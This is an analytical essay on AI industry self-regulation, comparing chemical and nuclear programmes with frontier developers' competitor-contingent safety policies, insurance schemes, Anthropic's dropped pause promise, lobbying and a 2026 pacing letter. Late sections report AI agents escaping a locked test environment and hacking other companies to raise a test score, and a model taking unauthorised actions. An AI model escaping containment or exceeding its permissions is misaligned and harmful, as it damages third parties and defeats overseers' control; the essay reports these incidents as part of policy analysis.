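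Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which covered more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, which nobody else had to check. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for poor performance, and antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on each other.

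King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the emissions that companies had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, 130 of which belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Companies that polluted more than expected for their sector were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each company with itself over time, so King and Lenox were confident only that membership had not helped.

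Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half in those years. After 1990 the decline sped up among non-members, but hardly at all among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to cut emissions among non-members, perhaps by drawing public attention to them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought these tests could mislead. Companies that find pollution hard to reduce may join to get help, and would then look worse than non-members even if the programme was useful. The stricter test relied on the few plants whose membership changed. They therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up in New Jersey, membership costs Dow less as a whole. Its Louisiana plant is then more likely to be in the programme, even though nothing has changed in Louisiana.

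In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) applied this method to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership *raised* a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered fewer plants, most tests showed no effect and some showed a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither they nor King and Lenox found the promised reduction.

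Their results for accidents were quite different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years. According to their presentation slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69 per cent.

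The 69 per cent estimate warrants some caution. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimate comes from a statistical model in which member plants would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members. Riskier companies probably did join, as King and Lenox's findings suggest, but that is a very large gap to infer from 304 accidents. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

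If both findings are correct, the likely explanation is money. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that a company can prevent many accidents by getting its managers to pay attention, which saves it money on insurance and lawsuits. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and may bring no profit, especially where the law does not restrict the chemical. Responsible Care may therefore have helped companies do what was already in their interest. The measures that AI developers say they cannot afford alone are more like cutting pollution.

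The programme made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but this may not have been enough to reduce accidents. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant average effect on accidents across 1,136 plants. The effect may have been too small to detect, or certification may change little when a bad result has few consequences for the company.

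### What the chemical programme lacked

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Outside teams every two years | Members graded themselves |
| What it judged | How well the plant ran | Whether managers followed certain practices |
| Penalty | Dearer insurance, possible loss of cover, a report to the regulator | Expulsion, which it never used for poor performance |
| What members shared | Reputation, property insurance and the cost of a major accident | Mainly reputation |
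| The state | A regulator that could close the plant | No regulator behind the programme's codes |

Reputation is a weak substitute for other safeguards, because a company can protect it without becoming safer. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other companies after the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. That was good for the companies, but it also gave them less reason to worry about each other's carelessness.

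The nuclear operators largely met their duty to change conditions, though only after an accident and under the threat of stricter government control. No utility could make the others safe on its own, but together they had money, skilled staff and access to their own plants, and they used all three. Chemical companies also had the means to inspect each other, and antitrust law did not stop them from hiring independent auditors. Instead, they spent the 1990s asking the public to trust unverified reports. They may have reduced accidents, but they refused to meet their duty on pollution.

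A voluntary programme can also prevent better rules. The oil spill commission describes how electric utilities that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency then backed away from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. AI developers that offer to regulate themselves instead of accepting a law invite the suspicion that they too are trying to prevent better rules.

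### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes in more detail the kind of jointly owned insurer that one of Saeri and colleagues' experts suggested. It would be a mutual modelled on NEIL that covers catastrophes and pays for safety research no single company wants to fund. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks such a mutual is unlikely to form on its own and wants the law to require the insurance. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, would limit the requirement to a few major developers and to catastrophic risks. He would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then be inspecting itself.

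Insurance is supposed to correct the fact that a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth A could cause a disaster costing D, where D is larger than A, and a precaution lowers the yearly chance of it by x. The precaution saves society xD a year on average, but saves the developer only xA. If the developer buys cover of M, and its premium falls to match its lower risk, its saving becomes

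x(A + M)

as long as A + M is no more than D. With A at $100 billion, D at $1,000 billion and x at 0.1 percentage points, the precaution is worth $1 billion a year to society and $100 million to the developer. Cover of $20 billion raises the developer's figure to just $120 million.

The premium therefore does little to deter the worst disasters, and it can make smaller ones more likely. If a disaster would cost $20 billion and the premium is the same however the developer behaves, the developer no longer loses anything by causing it. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer can avoid it only by inspecting each developer to see how careful it is.

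Those inspections are probably the best reason for a mutual. If the law requires cover, an insurer can stop a developer from operating by refusing it, a much greater loss for the developer than a higher premium. Members also have reason to want their rivals inspected strictly, because they would share the cost of any claim. Ordinary insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers from each other, but a single mutual would have no need to.

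However, developers first need to be liable for the damage. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a draft report on AI policy in California, argued that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that expects never to pay for a disaster has little to insure. INPO's founders didn't need a new statute, but they already shared liability under an old one. Developers could start inspecting each other now, but only legislatures and courts can settle what developers owe victims.

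*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws the lesson from nuclear power that private insurance alone cannot cover the largest losses, and that countries have needed common funds or pools of insurers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The price of such a bond would also show how likely investors think the disaster is, though with no past cases they would be guessing. No bond could compensate for a catastrophe that destroyed the financial system or killed most people, so preventing one would still require direct limits on what developers may do.

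### Paying for a rival's catastrophe

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if a frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the law should make the other frontier developers pay the rest. Each one's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. Friedman took the idea from the American funds through which insurance companies cover a failed insurer's debts.

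Suppose three equally risky developers are worth $100 billion each, and one causes damage of $250 billion. That developer pays $100 billion and the other two pay $75 billion each. Suppose one of the three then discovers a technique that lowers any developer's yearly chance of such a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Each rival that adopts it reduces the discoverer's expected costs by $75 million a year. The discoverer therefore gains by giving the technique to both rivals, unless this costs it more than $150 million a year in lost business. Without the scheme, sharing would save it nothing on liability. Friedman expects developers to respond by watching each other, sharing safety research and perhaps forming a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

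The scheme does less to make a developer careful about its own models, because a developer that causes a disaster still can't lose more than everything it has. If its share depends on computing power and revenue, it can reduce that share by being smaller but not by testing more thoroughly. The incentive to be smaller might slow the race a little, but the formula should also lower a developer's share for good results in independent inspections.

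Shared liability could even weaken a developer's reason to hold back in a race. If a disaster is equally likely whoever releases first, ordinary liability gives a developer in the example a reason to let its rival go first, because causing the disaster would cost it $100 billion more than letting the rival cause it. Under Friedman's scheme the difference shrinks to $25 billion, because the developer would pay $75 billion for its rival's disaster. If the damage were $1,000 billion, all three would be ruined whoever caused it, and the difference would disappear. The scheme then helps only if developers can restrain their rivals as well as watch them, for example through a mutual insurer that can refuse cover.

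Rivals given that power could collude. Developers that inspect each other could exchange plans for prices and release dates, or agree to keep safety standards low and hope the government pays for any disaster. Antitrust law restricts the first, but someone outside the industry has to watch for the second. A regulator with access to the inspection reports could do so, as the NRC does when INPO reports a dangerous plant.

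New companies could suffer too. A start-up that grew large enough to need cover would have to buy it from an insurer owned by its competitors, who could overcharge it or demand to see its technical secrets. Under shared liability, it might also owe money for the failures of much larger companies. Trout would limit the mutual to a few major developers, which would protect most small ones, and the law could require the mutual to accept any company that met published standards.

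Trade secrets would also be a problem for the established developers. The oil spill commission expected oil companies to resist inspectors from rival firms, because oil companies' technology varied more than that of nuclear plants and was more valuable to competitors. AI developers have at least as many secrets to protect. They could copy INPO's grades, salaries and link to insurance, but they would probably need permanent inspectors who did not go back to work for a rival.

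## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Frontier developers have no shared inspectorate like INPO. Each has written its own safety policy instead, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all described how their rivals' conduct could change their own. Such a promise is a competitor-contingent commitment, which applies only if rivals meet a stated condition, such as being far behind or equally careful, whereas a unilateral commitment applies whatever rivals do. A condition about rivals can lead a company to be more careful, but it can also permit it to be less careful.

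### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its charter of April 2018. It feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

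The assist clause in OpenAI's charter would remove one competitor from the race and give the leading project less reason to cut corners on safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it would also lower enmity, because a company that plans to join the winner has less to fear from losing. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects share its values and how close they are to success. It has kept competing with Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it would be hard to prove that this breaks the charter, because OpenAI can always doubt a rival's values or chances of success.

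In April 2025 OpenAI adopted a clause in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival.

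Whether OpenAI could meet the condition about overall risk depends on the kind of danger. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a pathogen, an attacker can use that model instead, so OpenAI's own safeguards against such requests prevent much less. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer. The framework covers both biological weapons and self-improving AI, so OpenAI would have to draw this distinction whenever it used the clause.

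The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents two companies with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. However, one reckless company without such a clause could still lead the others to lower their safeguards most of the way to its level.

Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It observed that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them, and it recommended these safeguards to the whole industry. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. The observation is reasonable, because protecting one model from thieves achieves less if they can steal an equivalent elsewhere. But Google DeepMind did not specify what event would release it from adopting the safeguards and, unlike OpenAI, did not promise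 to announce that it was using the exception.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause ended

Anthropic's initial commitment was closer to a unilateral one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for more dangerous models. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, say the promise covered deployment as well as development.

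The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, added a broader exception. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its extra contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This requirement is close to Heath's condition that a company must lobby for reform before it uses its rivals' conduct as an excuse.

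Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished. Second, the political climate was hostile to regulation. Third, Anthropic might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels on its own.

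Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher levels so loosely that any company could reach them, but it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Rejecting it was more honest than keeping a promise that required nothing, but it doesn't show that pausing had become impossible. Anthropic had introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, alone and at what it considered a reasonable cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the case the company feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones continue, and acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could still pause its own work, although doing so alone would not make the whole industry safe.

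In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The policy had never quite bound Anthropic, though it was easy to think it had. He did not see a voluntary pause as a core goal.

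He is right about the warnings, but permission to relax a promise when a rival behaves recklessly doesn't cover removing the promise before any rival has done so. Similarly, a bank that reserves the right to suspend withdrawals during a panic hasn't told its customers that it may suspend them merely because it expects a panic.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) was still in force when the company last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. A table in the policy lists the dangers alongside the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry. The plans and recommendations differ greatly for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical development work, search them for signs of danger, and fund unconventional security research. It recommends that every developer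 make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive.

Anthropic thinks the recommendations would keep catastrophic risk reliably low if everyone followed them, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It may therefore deploy models without the evidence it says safe deployment requires. An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic accepts a further obligation. Two concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those past the threshold for automated AI research.

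| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
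| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one is careless | Nothing specific |

The last row, which is not in the appendix, covers cases where the other conditions are not met. Anthropic cited this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. In such cases, the company says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

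The promise for a company in the lead applies to the developer best able to wait, which fits the special burden that Bradley and Saad place on leaders. Its weakness is that it lets Anthropic proceed if a rival catches up after four months, even if Anthropic still has no good argument that its model is safe. Anthropic may also never have enough of a lead for the promise to apply. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, expects the company to have less than a month to spare when it matters.

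The promise to match careful rivals depends on *all* of them. Suppose four competitors are near the frontier, and for each there is an 80 per cent chance that strong evidence of its care will be available. If these chances are independent, the condition holds with a probability of

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

A single careless developer, or a careful one that keeps its evidence secret, is enough to release Anthropic from its commitment. If every developer adopted the same clause, each would have a reason to stay careful as long as the others did. But if none were careful to begin with, no clause would take effect, and each developer could truthfully say it was waiting for the others. Something else, such as an offer, an inspection scheme or a law, would have to make developers careful in the first place.

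Still, the appendix has some value. Pinkert argued that agents must be willing to do their part if the others do theirs, and Anthropic has put that willingness in writing, with conditions that a rival or a government could try to meet. Anthropic also promises to match competitors' best affordable safeguards, so a rival that develops an effective, affordable safeguard can expect Anthropic to try to match it.

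### Whether outsiders could detect a breach

These promises are useful to others only if somebody can tell when they apply. This became a practical question on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had crossed the threshold.

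The threshold is hard to measure. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. Because progress compounds, if a normal year makes AI development 9 times as effective, a year at the doubled rate would have to make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. Anthropic has revised the definition more than once. The test in version 3.0 was whether a model *could* compress two years of progress into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace stays constant.

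METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's data for about eleven weeks. Its researchers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

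Outsiders could not repeat the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That danger is real, but a rival with a clause like Anthropic's would not have to be careful until it had strong evidence that Anthropic was, and the redactions make that evidence harder to get.

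Readers cannot tell which promise now binds Anthropic, even if they accept that it has met the threshold. The answer depends on whether a highly capable model is imminent and on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Where information is lacking, the policy lets Anthropic use its "best judgment". The company told investors it was evaluating the implications.

Some of the policy's other rules make a breach easier to detect. At least 200 employees receive the full text of each risk report. Staff can report violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important evidence, an independent reviewer must see that evidence and publish an opinion. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has also been able to demand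 an outside review and approve the choice of reviewer. But these measures mostly test whether Anthropic followed its procedures and reasoned honestly. They cannot establish that it broke a promise to delay, because the conditions for delay depend on its own assessment of its rivals.

### An accepted duty to change conditions

Anthropic also promises to "strive to advance" its recommendations for the industry by setting an example, solving technical problems, working through industry groups, and advocating policy. It adds that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. This amounts to accepting a duty to change conditions, because Anthropic identifies what it thinks one company cannot achieve, admits that rules for everyone could achieve it, and undertakes to help bring those rules about.

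The undertaking does not specify how much Anthropic must do. Its most definite part is a duty to report. If Anthropic concludes that AI is imposing a high risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by citing the risk that other developers create anyway, it must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and the trust must both approve the report if that justification plays a major role. If Anthropic judges the risk to be low, it does not have to report on its advocacy. This duty is better than none, but weaker than the 2024 exception, which would have required Anthropic to invest significantly in making the case for regulation.

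Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, is somewhat easier to check. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, nearly three months early, it completed a system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It tested the system against the results of outsiders who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Policy goals have no comparable test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish proposals on the speed of AI development by that date. Anyone will be able to see whether the proposals appear on time, but it will be much harder to see whether the company then pushes legislators to adopt them or quietly asks for something weaker.

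A company could make it easier to check whether it is meeting this duty by publishing, with each risk report, a list of the bills it supported or opposed, the amendments it asked for and the money it spent. Little of this would help a competitor build better models, so Anthropic's stated reason for its other redactions would hardly apply.

### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic's main argument for dropping the promise is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research and influence others. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic held that a single company's pause would change who leads without creating the broader deliberation needed. It wanted several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop together, each able to verify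 that the others had stopped. It also warned that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

The argument is strongest against a long pause while several reckless rivals are close behind. It is much weaker against short pauses, as Anthropic's conduct shows. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. One other leading developer had already revealed such a pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

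The policy did not clearly require either pause. Version 3.1 had only made explicit that Anthropic remained free to pause when it saw fit. A voluntary pause can protect the public as well as a promised one while it lasts, but rivals and governments can rely on it less because the company can end it without breaking its word. Suspending general release is also narrower than the 2023 promise, which covered training. A company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, and much of the danger from automated research arises inside the company.

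Some critics object more to how Anthropic reasons about its lead than to the missing promise. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there and left in the summer of 2026, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that people who believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. This is one former employee's account, but it describes the danger Gilabert saw, that a worse step accepted now for the sake of influence later perpetuates itself.

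In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (LessWrong, 2026), Nate Soares (So8res), a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything in their power to change the circumstances. A developer does owe more than a bystander, though a duty to do "everything" would leave no room for the ordinary work that pays for its advocacy and research.

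CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to develop AI at full speed until its AI is as powerful as it believes it could safely control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. METR's findings are consistent with the first part. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for a slower pace.

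### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that Anthropic improves the whole industry by competing in it. In a race to the top, one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and others copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or public goodwill. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. If he is right, a company can change its rivals' incentives without an agreement or a law, and leading the field may be one way to meet the duty to change conditions.

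His main evidence comes from recruiting. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and rivals compete hard for them. In the simple game, it would add a bonus for being careful. But the account supports his own strategy, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may cite a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

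The public record provides better evidence. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own, and that some companies have since introduced similar filters to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union then began to require developers to publish such frameworks. Williams and Freund regard the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws. Even CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

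It is harder to say how much of this Anthropic caused, because governments were pressing for the same thing. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind released its framework in May 2024, days before a second summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to write one. Governments gave the other companies a reason to publish a policy, and those companies may have learned from Anthropic's what one could look like.

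Exceptions can spread in the same way as safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its standards if a rival was careless. By April 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published clauses that made their own safeguards depend on what other companies did. Nobody has shown that they copied Anthropic, but if its example led them to adopt safety frameworks, it may also have encouraged the exceptions. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause could also influence rivals if they look to the most safety-minded developer to learn what responsible conduct requires.

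The more serious objection is that trying to lead speeds up AI development. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once and encouraging others to join both. He doubts that this trade-off is worthwhile, because he thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low and that a company can get others to raise theirs from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't leading still has this effect, though a weaker one. After the White House accord, however, Anthropic had said that "you can't do safety from second place".

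To justify leading, Anthropic must show that the additional influence it gains from being first outweighs the risk from the additional speed, not just that the industry is safer than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. The frameworks of 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence for this, because even if Anthropic inspired them, OpenAI was widely seen as the leading developer when Anthropic published its policy. Recruiting may depend more on position, since researchers like to work with the best models. But models of AI races suggest that a leader that speeds up gives its rivals a reason to do the same, which makes the additional speed more worrying. On present evidence, the race to the top is a good argument for adopting responsible practices but does little to justify being first.

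### Lobbying and political spending

Lobbying costs much less than a pause, so it is a good test of whether a company takes the duty to change conditions seriously. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, publicly listed nine Anthropic actions he found hard to reconcile with the company's warnings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. Amodei counted support for SB 53, the California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks, among the safety measures that had hurt Anthropic commercially. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, when AI regulation was very unpopular. He also mentioned export controls, which, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had stopped supporting. In 2025 Amodei had publicly opposed a federal attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them.

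Anthropic had been more cautious before that. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for amendments that would reduce the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks. The governor vetoed the bill.

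The most damaging evidence against Anthropic is a draft federal bill that it sent to a few congressional offices and that leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but he thought it would have overridden so much state law that it might have been worse than no bill. Calvin added that it seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that the company had only put its published ideas into legislative language at policymakers' request, and that the draft left out some of what it wanted. This did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026), who argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company's opening proposal suggests what compromises it would accept. Amodei conceded that Anthropic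 could have handled the matter better, and in November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states may exceed.

Judging a company's advocacy can depend on documents it does not normally publish. Without the leak, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's essays and public endorsements, which were more favourable to state laws than the draft was.

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political organisation that favours light regulation of AI, with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. In February 2026, twelve days before it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates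 who favour AI safeguards.

A company that reserves the right to relax its safeguards when rivals are careless has a particular reason to support rules that would prevent such carelessness. OpenAI can fairly say that the donation came from its president, Brockman, and not from the company. It can also say that preferring federal rules to state ones is legitimate. Even so, if a company's president helps pay for a campaign against a legislator who wrote such rules, the company should at least be able to name a binding rule it is working equally hard to pass.

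Anthropic has done more to meet the duty. It has supported laws that bind it as well as its rivals, spent money on candidates who want such laws and accepted outside inspection, so it isn't merely using the need for collective action as an excuse. Whether it has done enough is less clear. Calvin's list also includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and the gift to Public First Action is one 25,000th of that sum. The comparison is rough, because the deals cover several years and political influence does not grow in proportion to spending. Amodei calls the deals ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace, but such contracts can make a later slowdown unaffordable. A company that signs them therefore takes on a heavier duty to seek rules under which it could afford to wait.

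## The 2026 call to slow AI together, and antitrust law

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of rival developers jointly asked for such rules in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing. Amodei signed, as did two of Anthropic's other founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) also named Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta as signatories.

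A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to improve their score on a test of hacking skill. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

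The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not promise to do so themselves. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Signing was a reasonable contribution from a junior researcher, who can do little alone and may worry about their job. The copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. The total number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to Willison. A chief executive can do much more than sign, because he can also change how his company works.

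### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, as he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn much more from today's models than they could from those of 2023.

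He proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
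3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Only the first step came with a commitment, and only from Anthropic, which made it immediately and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators make the later steps more feasible, because a developer has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it.

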